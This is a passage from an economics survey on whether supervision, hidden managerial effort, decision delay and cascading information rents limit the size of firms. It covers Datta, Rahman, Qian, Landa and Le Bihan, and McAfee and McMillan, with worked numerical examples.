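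Mookherjee reports that Datta modelled supervisors whose bosses judge them this way, and that the copying argument still works under "plausible assumptions", at least when nobody colludes, so firm size has no limit. Mookherjee doesn't list the assumptions, but the standard example suggests what must be true for the argument to work.

A supervisor's laziness shows in his workers' performance only if they notice that he has stopped monitoring them and slack off in response. If they can't tell, they keep working and he appears to be doing his job well. Random monitoring keeps workers busy by leaving them unsure when they are being watched, but that uncertainty can also hide a lazy supervisor.

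Inspections must also detect neglect often enough. Suppose the owner picks one of her five supervisors at random and inspects one of his workers. A well-supervised worker always passes, while a neglected one fails half the time. An idle supervisor then loses his wage with probability 1/10 instead of 1/5, so the owner must pay him 10 instead of 5. This lowers profit as much as doubling his effort cost from 1 to 2 would, which is still well below the threshold of 4. The firm can grow without limit as long as neglected workers fail more than a quarter of inspections.

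A senior manager's idleness affects production workers only through the people between them, so it may be harder to detect at the bottom. Suppose each intervening level halves the chance that an inspection reveals it. Pay must then double with each level, which the firm in the standard example can afford at any size. If each level leaves only a third of the chance, pay must triple with each level, and the best depth is two levels. If each level leaves a fifth or less, the firm has a finite best size however much its workers bring in.

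So hidden supervisory effort can limit firm size, but only if the signs of neglect fade quickly from one level to the next. By contrast, Datta suggests in the abstract that a growing firm may keep control even more easily when it cannot directly observe supervisors' effort. This may be because inspecting one worker at the bottom gives the firm evidence about every manager above him.

### Comparing supervisors' reports

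Datta also points out that all the models in the survey give each employee exactly one boss, for convenience, although many real firms don't. A 1999 working paper by Masatoshi Tsumagari drops this restriction. In his model, supervisors have overlapping duties, and the firm compares each one's reports with those of his neighbours. The firm can then grow by adding supervisors at the same level instead of adding levels. According to Mookherjee, firm size is again unlimited, this time under "reasonable conditions", which he also leaves unstated.

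One condition that seems hard to avoid is that supervisors must have something to find out. If every worker always works, two idle supervisors who both write "all well" will always agree. Suppose instead that they report the output of a worker they share, which is high or low with equal probability even when he works hard. A supervisor who doesn't look will match an attentive colleague only half the time. If he loses his wage whenever they disagree, a wage of 2 is enough to make looking worthwhile when it takes an effort of 1.

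The other condition is that comparing reports must take very little of the owner's time. Suppose she can check the reports of only 50 supervisors a week. If she has 500, she checks each one's reports one week in ten, and the wage that keeps him attentive rises from 2 to 20. If each supervisor has five workers and each team earns 25 before the supervisor's wage, her profit is highest at about 312 supervisors. Her time would limit the firm's size, much as it did when she watched all the workers herself. If a clerk or a computer can compare the reports at a low, constant cost per report, this limit disappears.

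Comparing supervisors' reports takes little effort, but it doesn't catch supervisors who all stop looking and write "high" every week. Their reports match, so they all get paid. They can do this without a secret agreement if each expects their neighbours to do the same.

### Planting something to find

A firm can catch lazy supervisors without relying on their neighbours if it already knows what they should find. Rahman (2012) proposes a contract based on this idea in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, a title taken from Alchian and Demsetz. His 2010 version of the paper introduces the contract with a story about Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the money in the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills.

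Only Bob knows whether he has counted. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can give that answer every night without opening the till. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

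Rahman gives many real examples of this. The American airport security agency puts images of bombs on its inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in with all the cash. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, people who check the quality of images occasionally receive an image whose quality is already known.

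To apply the method to the standard example, the owner privately tells each worker to idle in randomly chosen weeks, one in ten on average, and doesn't pay him for those weeks. Each supervisor still checks one of his five workers at random, at an effort cost of 1, and reports what he saw. The owner pays him 1.11 for correctly reporting that the worker was working, 10 for correctly reporting that he was idle, and nothing for a wrong report.

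A supervisor who looks earns an average of 2 a week (0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10). One who doesn't look earns an average of only 1, whether they always write "working" or always write "idle". The difference just covers the effort of looking.

The supervisor now costs 2 a week instead of 5. The tests reduce the team's earnings before his pay from 25 to 22.5, so the firm makes 20.5 from the team after paying him, compared with 20 when the owner could see whether he was supervising. These figures don't depend on the firm's size, so the firm can still grow without limit if sending the instructions and marking the reports costs little per supervisor.

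The lost work may even be unnecessary. Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless that the supervisor must report, such as changing the colour of his socks. This would work as long as the supervisor can't see the worker's socks without also seeing whether he is working.

Rarer tests require larger rewards. If the owner arranges for the worker to be idle only one week in a hundred, the reward for spotting it must be 100. A firm that can pay at most 20 for a correct report must run a test at least one week in twenty. The method also depends on secrecy, because if the worker tells the supervisor about the test, the supervisor can collect the reward without looking.

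Rahman then addresses the regress itself by considering a supervisor who departs from his instructions in a way that no test could reveal. By definition, such a departure leaves the probabilities of all the reports unchanged, whatever the workers do. The supervisor therefore catches idle workers just as well, and the firm doesn't need to prevent the departure. If Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them and always gets the same totals, Ann loses nothing. He might later replace weighing with another equivalent method, but if he has only finitely many options, he must eventually reach one where no undetectable switch would benefit him.

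The result requires that some kind of monitoring can detect each way workers might shirk. If the firm can also pay large enough rewards, it can get as close as it likes to having everyone work, without needing an endless supply of monitors.

### Whether the owner herself will check

Someone still has to run the tests. Alchian and Demsetz trusted the owner to monitor because she keeps the profit, but Rahman argues that keeping the profit can give her the wrong incentive. By the time she can check on an employee, he has already worked or shirked, and if she confirms that he worked, she has to pay him from that profit. She therefore prefers not to confirm it if they will never deal with each other again.

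The standard example avoids this problem by paying everyone in full unless a check reveals shirking, but it has a similar one. If all the owner's subordinates work, her checks never catch anyone, so she gains nothing by checking. Once her subordinates realise this, they have no reason to work.

Suppose each check costs the owner 0.5 and saves a wage of 5 when it reveals a shirker. She will check only if she expects at least one subordinate in ten to be shirking. If a tenth of the people directly under her idle and their whole divisions idle with them, average revenue per production worker falls from 10 to 9. This loss occurs only at the top and does not grow as levels are added. Revenue still exceeds the ceiling of 6.25 on wages, so the firm can still grow without limit. An owner who expects to run the firm for years also has an incentive to protect her reputation for checking, though Rahman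 notes that repeated dealings do not remove the inefficiency completely.

An owner may do better by hiring a supervisor than by checking the worker herself. Strausz (1995), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1997, finds that delegation benefits the owner even when the supervisor is no better at monitoring than she is. When the owner monitors, the worker's pay has to give him a reason to work and her a reason to check. A supervisor is paid separately, so the owner can adjust each person's incentives more precisely. Delegation also lets her commit to wage arrangements that she otherwise could not.

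Hidden monitoring effort can therefore be a reason to add a supervisor, even in a firm small enough for the owner to watch everyone. This helps explain why a firm might have a hierarchy, but not why the hierarchy would stop growing. One limitation is that Strausz's supervisor finds hard evidence he can show the owner, which Bob cannot do.

### When bosses can only keep or fire

Some bosses cannot adjust pay based on a subordinate's reports. A government minister, for example, may be able to do little more than keep or dismiss the head of an agency. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) studies a chain of people in this position, with a principal such as voters at the top.

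At the bottom, an agent sees whether conditions are good or bad and then chooses high or low effort. Conditions and effort determine his chance of success. The first overseer can pay to investigate both, then keeps or fires the agent. The second overseer can also investigate, then keeps or fires the first, and so on up the chain. An overseer is more likely to learn the truth if the one below him has learned it. The principal can't investigate. She sees only the outcome and everyone's decisions, then keeps or fires the top overseer.

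Suppose high effort succeeds 80 percent of the time in good conditions and 20 percent in bad ones, and low effort halves both rates. Conditions are good 40 percent of the time. A principal with a single overseer can motivate him to investigate only by rewarding decisions that match the outcome, for example by keeping the overseer if he kept an agent who succeeded or fired one who failed. The overseer then keeps the agent only if success is more likely than failure. In bad conditions, even a hard-working agent will probably fail, so the overseer fires the agent regardless of effort. The agent therefore works hard only in good conditions, whatever the wage.

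A second overseer solves this problem. The principal keeps the second overseer if he kept the first and the agent succeeded, or if he fired the first and the agent failed, regardless of what the first did with the agent. The second overseer therefore investigates to predict the outcome. Without information, he expects failure and fires the first overseer, so the first investigates too, to make the second more likely to learn when conditions are good. Because the first overseer's job no longer depends on how he treats the agent, he is free to keep an agent who worked hard when conditions were bad.

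The arrangement can also be cheaper than having no overseers. Suppose low effort saves the agent 0.25. Without overseers, a principal who keeps him only if he succeeds must make his job worth 2.5 to him, because in bad conditions effort raises his chance of success by only 10 percentage points. Now suppose the first overseer's investigations succeed 80 percent of the time, and the second's succeed 80 percent of the time if the first learned the truth and 20 percent if he did not. If each investigation costs 0.05, the jobs must be worth 0.31 to the agent, 0.26 to the first overseer and 0.31 to the second, or 0.88 in total. Two overseers are cheaper than none if each investigation costs less than about 0.19.

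In this example, however, the first overseer loses his job 73 percent of the time even though everyone does what he should. He also gains nothing by treating the agent fairly. The model assumes he does so because he has no reason not to, but a small grudge or favour could change his mind. Raising his wage would not help, because keeping his job doesn't depend on how he treats the agent.

Adding overseers does not make any new level of effort possible, but it changes how much the jobs must be worth. A third overseer with the same abilities as the second would reduce the value needed for the first overseer's job from 0.26 to 0.10 and leave the second's unchanged. If investigating costs the third overseer 0.05, his own job would have to be worth 1.04, because he must be willing to investigate even when the second has learned nothing. Adding him would lower the total value needed across the jobs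 only if investigating cost him less than about 0.0075. Landa and Le Bihan prove that there are always conditions under which a further overseer lowers this total, but in this example they are demanding.

The principal can also be worse off when overseers can discover the truth independently, because someone whose boss may find out anyway has less reason to investigate. Landa and Le Bihan find that the principal can provide the strongest incentives when an overseer can learn nothing unless the one below him has done his job.

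These results hold only if the overseers decide before they know the outcome. If they already know whether it was a success or a failure, none of them investigates, whatever the wage. Each overseer can work out which decision his boss will reward from the outcome and the decisions below him, so learning how hard the agent worked would not help him keep his job. The overseers then add to the wage bill without improving the agent's effort. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, finds a milder effect in a model where the principal does the checking. Checking after receiving more information worsens the conflict between motivating the agent to work and motivating the principal to check, and requires steeper incentives.

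Landa and Le Bihan vary the length of a chain rather than the size of a firm. Each level contains one person, so another overseer adds a wage but no workers whose output would help pay for it. Their model also lacks the rising pay that could stop a firm from growing. Overseers in the middle of a long chain need the same pay if they have the same costs and abilities, however many people are above or below them.

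## Managers' effort that multiplies down the levels

Managers decide what their teams work on, and a bad decision near the top can waste the work of thousands of diligent people. The standard example leaves this out, because its supervisors matter only for keeping other people working. Qian's 1994 model allows for it by multiplying each worker's output by the effort of every manager above them.

In Williamson's model, firm size is limited because a fixed loss at each level multiplies down the hierarchy. In Qian's model, the owner can pay managers to reduce that loss, and later economists disagree about whether this removes the limit.

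### Effort as something the owner buys

Let a be the share of full effort that an employee puts in, so that a = 1 means he does everything he could. Number the levels from the top, so that the owner's direct subordinates work at a₁ and the production workers at a_L. With a constant span, the revenue formula that Mookherjee gives for the model is

Revenue = P·s^L·a₁·a₂·…·a_L

If two levels of managers work at 0.9 and 0.8 and the workers at 0.7, the product of their efforts is 0.504, and a worker who could bring in 10 brings in 5.04. In Calvo and Wellisz's model he would bring in 7, because only his own effort counts.

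Wages follow the same efficiency-wage rule as before, except that effort now comes in degrees. The owner sets a required effort a for each level and must pay each employee there s·ψ(a), where ψ(a) is the employee's disutility from working at that effort. In this version, a supervisor's own effort doesn't change the chance that he catches anyone, and it affects the firm only through the product in the revenue formula.

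The owner chooses the efforts, wages, spans and number of levels together. Qian finds that in the best hierarchy both effort and pay fall from each level to the one below. This is because, in the formula, a manager who works 1 percent harder raises the output of everyone under him by 1 percent. At a span of 5, a first-line supervisor has five workers under him, and a manager four levels above the workers has 625. The extra effort is equally hard for both managers, so the owner asks more of the senior one and has to pay him more.

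Qian also describes how, as a hierarchy expands without any improvement in technology, workers put in less effort and earn less, top managers work harder and earn more, and wages become increasingly skewed. Workers put in less effort because each added level reduces the value of their work. A worker's full effort is worth 10 to the owner if every manager above him also works fully, but only 5.9 if there are five levels of managers above him, each working at 0.9 of full effort.

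Multiplication also changes the best span. The table compares three ways of organising 64 production workers, with an effort cost of 1 and a wage equal to the span.

| Span | Levels | Wage bill | Profit if nothing is lost | Profit if each level loses 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 252 | 388 | 88 |
| 4 | 3 | 336 | 304 | 131 |
| 8 | 2 | 576 | 64 | −58 |

Without losses, the narrowest span is the most profitable, as in Chen's model. With losses, a span of 4 does better than a span of 2, which needs too many levels. The wider span is also more realistic.

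Goubko and Mishin report that the best span in Qian's model is always greater than e, or about 2.72. Chen points out that Qian simplifies by treating the number of levels as continuous, so a firm could have 3.7 levels. The bound probably comes from this simplification, which makes the wage cost per production worker in a tall firm ψ·s/ln(s). That cost is lowest when the span s equals e. If output is also lost at each level, the owner has a reason to use fewer levels and therefore a span wider than e.

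### The size of the limit if everyone works equally hard

In the simplest case, wages stay at 5 and everyone in the standard example works at the same effort, slightly below 1. Multiplying effort down the levels then reproduces Williamson's fixed leakage, so at an effort of 0.95 the best depth is again eight levels.

At an effort of 0.99, the best depth is 46 levels, which would require about 10³² production workers, so the limit doesn't matter in practice. A firm with ten levels would employ nearly ten million production workers and lose about 10 percent of its output to imperfect effort, leaving revenue of 9.04 per production worker against a wage cost of 6.25. The loss would lower the firm's profit but wouldn't stop it from growing.

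The limit moves from eight levels to 46 when effort rises by four percentage points, so it depends almost entirely on how close to full effort people can get. The level at which effort rises also matters. In a firm with five levels and 3,125 production workers, where everyone works at 0.95 of full effort, each production worker brings in 7.74. Suppose the owner can halve the shortfall on one level, raising effort there from 0.95 to 0.975, by doubling that level's pay. Output rises by 2.6 percent whichever level she chooses, which is worth about 0.20 per production worker. The extra pay costs 5 per production worker if she chooses the production workers, but only 25 in all, or 0.008 per production worker, if she chooses the five people directly under her.

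An owner who sets efforts sensibly would therefore spend heavily on diligence at the top, where there are few managers, rather than hold effort equal across levels. The product of the efforts would then shrink much more slowly than it does at a constant 0.95. Commentators on Qian disagree about whether it shrinks slowly enough for the firm to grow without limit.

### Three accounts of what Qian proved

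Mookherjee splits the model into two cases. If an employee can only work fully or not at all, the owner makes everyone work fully. The product of the efforts is then 1, the model reduces to Calvo and Wellisz's, and firm size has no limit. In the other case, effort can take any value between 0 and 1, and its cost grows without bound as it approaches 1, so nobody works at full effort. Mookherjee argues that efforts must stay some distance below 1, so their product, and with it the firm's revenue, shrinks towards zero as levels are added. He concludes that this firm's size is limited, but is unimpressed by the result because the limit comes entirely from losses that "remain unexplained".

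According to Goubko and Mishin, however, Qian proves that profit is an increasing and concave function of firm size. If so, each extra worker adds less profit than the one before, but the firm always gains by growing. Goubko and Mishin read Qian as agreeing with Beckmann that a management hierarchy cannot limit a firm's growth.

Chen says in a footnote that Qian's model takes firm size as given. The firm has a fixed amount of capital and a fixed ratio of capital to labour, which together determine how many workers it has. Chen adds that if the firm could choose its capital, its size would become infinite, and credits this point to Meagher (2003), *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy*.

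Chen's account is compatible with Goubko and Mishin's. Profit can rise with size even in a model that takes size as given, and an owner free to choose would then pick the largest size available. Qian's abstract fits this reading. Qian lists efforts, wages, spans and the number of levels among the things the model determines, but not the number of workers. Qian then describes what changes as the hierarchy expands, without saying whether expansion would ever stop raising profit.

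Meagher's paper extends Qian's model by deriving the size of the hierarchy instead of assuming it, and by letting management technology vary. It predicts that better information technology produces larger hierarchies. An infinite hierarchy can't get larger, so something in the extended model must keep it finite. Meagher finds the prediction confirmed in published historical work on the emergence of the modern corporation. That history is weak evidence for any one mechanism, because the railways and telegraphs that helped managers keep control also opened larger markets to their firms.

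Two accounts of Qian's result agree and a third contradicts them, so it remains unclear what Qian proved. Arithmetic can settle the separate question of whether Mookherjee's conclusion follows from the assumptions he lists.

### A firm that outgrows its losses

The following example is not from Qian or any of his commentators. It keeps the span at 5 and meets Mookherjee's condition that the cost of effort grows without bound as effort approaches 1. Let

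ψ(a) = a/(1 − a)

Half effort then costs an employee 1, an effort of 0.9 costs 9, and one of 0.99 costs 99. The owner asks the production workers for an effort of 1/2, their supervisors for 3/4, the next level up for 7/8, and so on. In general, an employee k levels above the workers puts in

a = 1 − 2^(−(k+1))

Each manager's shortfall from full effort is half that of the people directly under him. Wages are five times the effort cost: 5 for the workers, 15 for their supervisors, 35 for the next level and 75 for the one after that. Effort and pay both fall from the top of the firm to the bottom, as Qian found they should. Pay triples at the first promotion, and the ratio between successive levels then declines towards 2. Because each manager has 5 direct subordinates, the number of managers falls faster than their pay rises at each higher level.

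| Depth | Product of the efforts | Wage cost per production worker | Profit if P = 30 | Profit if P = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 8.00 | 81 | 175 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 9.40 | 55 | 466 |
| 4 | 0.308 | 10.00 | −482 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 10.25 | −4,087 | 5,226 |

As the firm gets taller, the wage cost per production worker approaches 10.42 and the product of the efforts approaches 0.289. Each production worker then brings in about 0.289·P, which exceeds this wage cost if the price P is above about 36. At any such price, profit grows without limit as the owner adds levels.

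So Mookherjee's conclusion does not follow from the assumptions he lists. Everyone in this firm works below full effort, as he says they must, but efforts get closer to 1 towards the top instead of staying a fixed distance below it. The shortfalls shrink fast enough that the product of the efforts converges to a positive number. Near-perfect effort is expensive, but the firm pays very few people for it. A manager nine levels above the workers puts in an effort of 0.999 and earns 5,115, about a thousand times a worker's wage. A firm with ten levels employs only five such managers, and together they cost it less than 0.003 per production worker.

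The results at a price of 40 also have the shape that Goubko and Mishin attribute to Qian, with profit concave and always rising as the firm grows. Each extra worker adds 5.0 to profit as the firm grows from one level to two, 2.9 from two to three, 1.9 from three to four and 1.5 from four to five. This contribution falls towards 1.13 but never below it.

At a price of 30, the same firm does have a best size. With a span of 5, even the best possible effort schedule lowers the price needed for unlimited growth only from 36.1 to 35.9. The halving schedule does nearly as well because it is close to what an owner would choose. She should raise a manager's effort until the extra pay equals the value of the extra output from the people under him. With this cost function, his shortfall from full effort should be roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of workers below him.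 That number is five times larger at each level up, so the shortfall should fall by a factor of about 2.2.

A firm can still grow without limit when managers' effort multiplies down the levels, but the price it needs is about three times as high. If only the workers' own effort affected output, the owner could ask everyone for half effort at a wage of 5. Each worker would bring in P/2 and cost at most 6.25, so any price above 12.5 would be enough.

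### When effort at the top runs out

The example would fail if employees couldn't get close enough to full effort. Suppose the owner follows the same schedule at a price of 40, but no employee's effort can exceed 0.95 at any wage. The first four levels are unaffected, but every further level loses 5 percent. The best depth is then seven levels, with 78,125 production workers, and a higher price raises this limit but doesn't remove it. With a maximum effort of 0.99, the best depth is 17 levels, with about 760 billion production workers, far more than the world's population.

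A maximum of this kind is plausible if the multiplier measures how good a manager's decisions are. A chief executive who works as hard as anyone can will still misjudge markets and back the wrong projects. A higher wage may attract someone better, but it's hard to believe that a high enough wage could always halve the remaining errors. If it can't, Williamson's limit returns, due more to fallibility than to laziness.

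The limit can also return without a strict maximum if the cost of near-perfect effort rises fast enough. In the example, halving the shortfall roughly doubles the cost of effort. Even if each halving multiplied the cost by 100, the firm could still grow without limit at a high enough price, because the owner could let the shortfall shrink more slowly, by a tenth per level.

If each halving of the shortfall squares the cost, however, no price is high enough. At a span of 5, each level has a fifth as many people as the one below, so the firm can afford to let the effort cost per person grow about fivefold per level, but no faster. The smallest affordable shortfall k levels above the workers is then about 1/(1.6·k) once k is large. These shortfalls shrink as k grows, but their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the product of the efforts falls to zero.

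Even then the decline is slow. In a tall firm, doubling the number of levels cuts the owner's revenue per worker by about a third. Going from 10 levels to 20 multiplies the workforce by almost ten million, so a firm with comfortable margins would run out of people to hire long before it reached the limit. An owner who could double the span at each level up would face no limit, because the number of managers would shrink even faster with each level. But managers ten levels above the workers would each have 2,560 direct subordinates.

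In Goubko and Mishin's own model, managers' effort also multiplies down the levels, and a firm can likewise grow without limit only if managers of larger units work harder.

### Whether managers' effort should multiply

Mookherjee objects mainly to the revenue formula. In a firm whose managers only supervise, he sees no reason why their effort should affect output except by changing how hard their subordinates work. If five workers put in a full week, they produce a full week's output even if their supervisor did nothing. Multiplying that output by the supervisor's effort reintroduces Williamson's assumed loss in another form.

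He allows that managers may do things other than supervise, and quotes the business historian Alfred Chandler, who says that executives coordinate, appraise and plan. They allocate tasks among the managers below them, provide equipment and materials, and replace people who are not performing. Supervision in the standard example covers only the appraising.

Multiplication is most plausible for planning and coordination. If a director chooses a product that nobody wants, every hour that his 625 workers spend on it is wasted, however hard they and their supervisors work. If materials arrive late at a factory, everyone in it waits. These losses are proportional to the output of everyone below the responsible manager, as the formula requires. If the work has value only when managers on two levels each get something right, and each independently does so 90 percent of the time, the work has value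 81 percent of the time.

But adding a level of managers often divides up decisions that someone already had to make, rather than creating a new way for the work to fail. The top level's decisions might govern half of what each worker produces, the next level's a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. If every level gets its share 90 percent right, the total loss never exceeds 10 percent, because the shares never add up to more than the whole. A worker in the standard example would still bring in at least 9, well above his cost of 6.25, and the firm could grow without limit even if no manager did better than 0.9.

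Subordinates can also make up for a poor boss. A factory manager who receives no plan may write his own, and a foreman who receives a foolish one may ignore it. The formula doesn't allow for this, because if one manager's effort is zero, everyone below him produces nothing.

When managers' effort multiplies down the levels, distant parts of the firm affect each other. In Chen and Suen's general model of hierarchies, what happens on one level directly affects only the levels next to it. Once the owner has decided how many people to put on a given level, she can work out the best arrangements above and below it separately. Their monitoring example, which follows Calvo and Wellisz, fits this description because output depends only on the number of production workers. Qian's formula doesn't fit, because a lazy director lowers the value of a worker's effort five levels down. The more the workers'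 output depends on decisions that only senior managers can make, the better Qian's formula describes a real firm. It will describe a carmaker designing a single new model better than a chain of restaurants, where one branch can do well while another closes.

### Delay as a loss that pay cannot remove

Qian's model also builds on work by Michael Keren and David Levhari on the delays managers add to a firm's decisions. Their first model, *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), takes the number of productive units as given and minimises the sum of wages and the cost of slow decisions. In the model, spans should generally widen from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. The more speed matters relative to wages, the more equal the spans become, and if wages don't matter, they are the same on every level. The paper cites evidence that businesses have wider spans lower down,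 while armies, which care less about cost, have more uniform ones.

Efficiency wages alone would make spans wider at the top. In the standard example, the owner did best with 12 direct subordinates while each supervisor had only five. The evidence on spans therefore suggests that something besides monitoring shapes real hierarchies. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) derives narrower spans at the top from a different cause. In its model, managers must coordinate their subordinates to avoid wasteful duplication, and under simple conditions higher-level managers spend more time doing so.

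Keren and Levhari (1983), in *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs*, then asked whether coordination limits the size of firms. In their model, output falls as administrators take longer to coordinate production. They first found the cheapest hierarchy for each number of production workers, and then the conditions under which average cost eventually rises, which can happen even if production itself becomes more efficient with scale. They concluded that firm size has a limit under "reasonable, though not all, conditions".

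Delay can limit even a firm in which everybody works fully. Suppose that in the standard example each level delays decisions by a week, and each week of delay reduces revenue by 0.5 per production worker. Revenue per worker is 9.5 at one level, 9 at two and 6.5 at seven, while the wage cost per worker never exceeds 6.25. The best depth is seven levels, with 78,125 production workers, and an eighth level would turn the profit into a loss. The losses from delay add up from level to level instead of multiplying, but they still have no upper bound.

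In the earlier example, the owner avoided multiplied losses by nearly eliminating them at the top, where only a few people needed extra pay. She may not be able to do the same with delay. Reading and discussing a report takes time even for a diligent manager, and a week lost in the chief executive's office holds up everyone waiting for his decision. If she could start with a delay of one week and halve it at each successive level, the total would never exceed two weeks and the limit on firm size would disappear. Otherwise, she can keep most decisions from reaching the top.

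Keren and Levhari added that option in *Decentralization, aggregation, control loss and costs in a hierarchical model* (1989), where a firm can delegate decisions but loses some control by doing so. Superiors work from combined figures instead of individual observations, which saves them time but introduces errors into their decisions. The firm weighs both effects when it chooses its structure.

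## Private information and rents added at each level

Subordinates can deliberately mislead a superior because they know things he doesn't. A worker knows how hard a job is for him, and a supplier knows what his materials cost. Economists call this private information, and a random check of effort doesn't reveal it. In the standard example, a supervisor only needs to see whether a worker is working, because everyone knows that the effort costs him 1. If it might cost him 2 or 4, the supervisor can't tell which by watching him work.

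### The price of not knowing a cost

Suppose an owner wants a job done that is worth 10 to her. The job costs the worker 2 or 4 with equal probability, and only he knows which. She can verify that he has done the job, and she makes him a single offer. If she offers 4, he always accepts and she earns 6. If she offers 2, he accepts only when his cost is low, so she earns 8 half the time, or 4 on average. So she offers 4, and a worker whose cost is 2 keeps a rent of 2.

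She would save the rent by offering 2 if the job were worth less to her. At a value of 5, an offer of 4 earns her 1 and an offer of 2 earns her 1.5 on average. She then offers 2, and the job stays undone whenever it costs 4, even though it is worth 5. The value at which she switches is 6, so she behaves as if the high cost were 6 instead of 4. Economists call this higher figure the virtual cost. It includes the extra rent she must give a low-cost worker in order to employ a high-cost one as well. If the cost is low with probability q, then

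Virtual cost = high cost + (q/(1 − q))·(high cost − low cost)

### Adding managers

Suppose the owner now leaves the job to a supervisor, who pays the worker out of what she pays him. The supervisor knows no more about the worker's cost than she does, and she sees only whether the job gets done. If she pays the supervisor T for a finished job, he can offer the worker 4 and keep T − 4 every time, or offer 2, which the worker accepts only half the time, and keep T − 2 when he does. The supervisor offers 4 only if T − 4 ≥ (T − 2)/2, so T must be at least 6. He faces the same choice the owner faced before, so she has to pay him the virtual cost of 6 to get the job done every time.

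A director placed above the supervisor faces the same choice, except that he must now offer 6 to be sure of the job. He does so only if the owner pays him at least 10. With m managers between the owner and the worker, the price that gets the job done every time is

Price = low cost + (high cost − low cost)/(1 − q)^m

Each manager in this example doubles the gap between the price and the low cost. With two managers, the owner's 10 divides as follows.

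| Level | Receives | Pays or bears | Keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Supervisor | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Worker | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The owner earns nothing. She does better by offering the director 2, which he and the supervisor pass on to the worker. She then earns 4 on average, but half the jobs stay undone. In *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, Mookherjee (2006) calls this build-up a "cascading" of information rents. It resembles a manufacturer and a shop each adding a profit margin to the same product.

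Rents build up only where a superior knows less than his subordinate. A supervisor who knew the worker's cost would pay him exactly that and keep the rent the worker used to get. The owner would still pay 4, as she did without a supervisor. If the supervisor knows the cost but the director above him doesn't, the owner pays 6 instead of 10.

### McAfee and McMillan's limit

McAfee and McMillan (1990) argued in the working paper *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* that rents of this kind limit firm size. In their model, the owner knows less about the firm's capabilities than the people who work in it. She can recover some of their rents by paying them less than the full value of what they add, but the firm then produces inefficiently. Mookherjee describes the version with one productive agent and one manager. The manager knows no more than the owner about the agent's cost, and limited liability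 protects him from losses.

They found that the inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy and on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. To see why elasticity matters, suppose the firm's cost per unit is 2 or 4 and only the workers know which. When the cost is low, the owner produces as much as she would if she knew it. When it is high, she sets output as if the cost were 6 with no managers, 10 with one and 18 with two. The table shows her output when the cost is high as a share of what she would produce if she knew the cost.

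| Managers between owner and workers | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.2% |

The same markup hurts a firm far more when customers can easily go elsewhere. In the published version of the paper, McAfee and McMillan (1995) relate the cost to the distance between the person with the information and the person who decides. They conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry, because it needs rents to function. For example, if competition pushes the value of a job down to 5, an owner who deals directly with workers can still have every job done at a profit, but an owner with two managers cannot, because the owner would have to pay 10.

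### Whether markups stop a firm from growing

Rents that rise with every level do not limit the firm's size, because the owner can always offer less and accept that fewer jobs get done. In the two-cost example, she can earn 4 per worker by offering 2, however many levels the firm has, so she can add levels without limit.

That escape works so well only because half the workers have exactly the lowest cost. Her problem is harder when costs are spread evenly between 2 and 4. The prices that get every job done are again 4, 6, 10 and 18, but a low offer now attracts few workers. The table assumes a span of 5 and a value of 10 per job, with every superior paying by the job. In the last column, each worker also costs the owner 1 to retain, whether or not he takes the job.

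| Depth | Workers | Best price for the owner to offer | Share of jobs done | Profit per worker | Total profit | Total profit with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | all | 6 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 6 | all | 4 | 100 | 75 |
| 3 | 125 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 | 250 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 | 6 | 1/4 | 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1,562.5 | −1,562.5 |

From the second level on, each further level halves the profit per worker but multiplies the number of workers by five, so total profit still grows. Without upkeep, the markup would stop growth only if the span were 2 or less. With upkeep of 1, the best depth is three levels. A smaller upkeep allows more levels, but any positive upkeep eventually exceeds the shrinking profit per worker. The markup and the upkeep together therefore limit this firm's size.

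The owner could avoid that limit by paying a supervisor only if all five of his workers finish, instead of paying him by the job. Workers' costs are again 2 or 4, each independent of the others. Offering one worker 2 instead of 4 could save the supervisor 2, but he would have a one-in-two chance of losing the whole payment. A rent of 2 for the whole team is therefore enough to make him offer all five workers 4, whereas paying by the job required a rent of 2 per worker. If the owner applies the same rule at every level, each manager gets a rent of 2 however many people are under him. The cost per job then rises from 4 towards 4.5 as levels are added, and the firm can grow without limit.

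This works because a manager can't count on five separate workers all having low costs. If one cause, such as the price of fuel, sets all their costs, he can offer everyone 2 and still have an even chance of success. His rent then goes back to 2 per worker.

Competition between workers can also shrink an intermediary's rent. Bai, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer*, study an employer who can reach freelance workers only through an online platform. In one example, a task is worth 2 on average and the platform has two workers, whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer would earn 1.33 by dealing with them directly but earns only 0.77 through the platform, a loss of 42 percent. The loss shrinks toward zero as the number of competing workers grows, provided the distribution of costs meets a standard regularity condition. An intermediary therefore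 costs the employer much less when it chooses among hundreds of workers than when only one can do the job.

### Fines and the right to quit

Limited liability sustains the markup in much the same way as it raised the efficiency wage. If the owner could fine the supervisor an amount F whenever the job stays undone, he would offer the worker 4 as long as T − 4 ≥ (T − 2)/2 − F/2, which simplifies to

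T ≥ 6 − F
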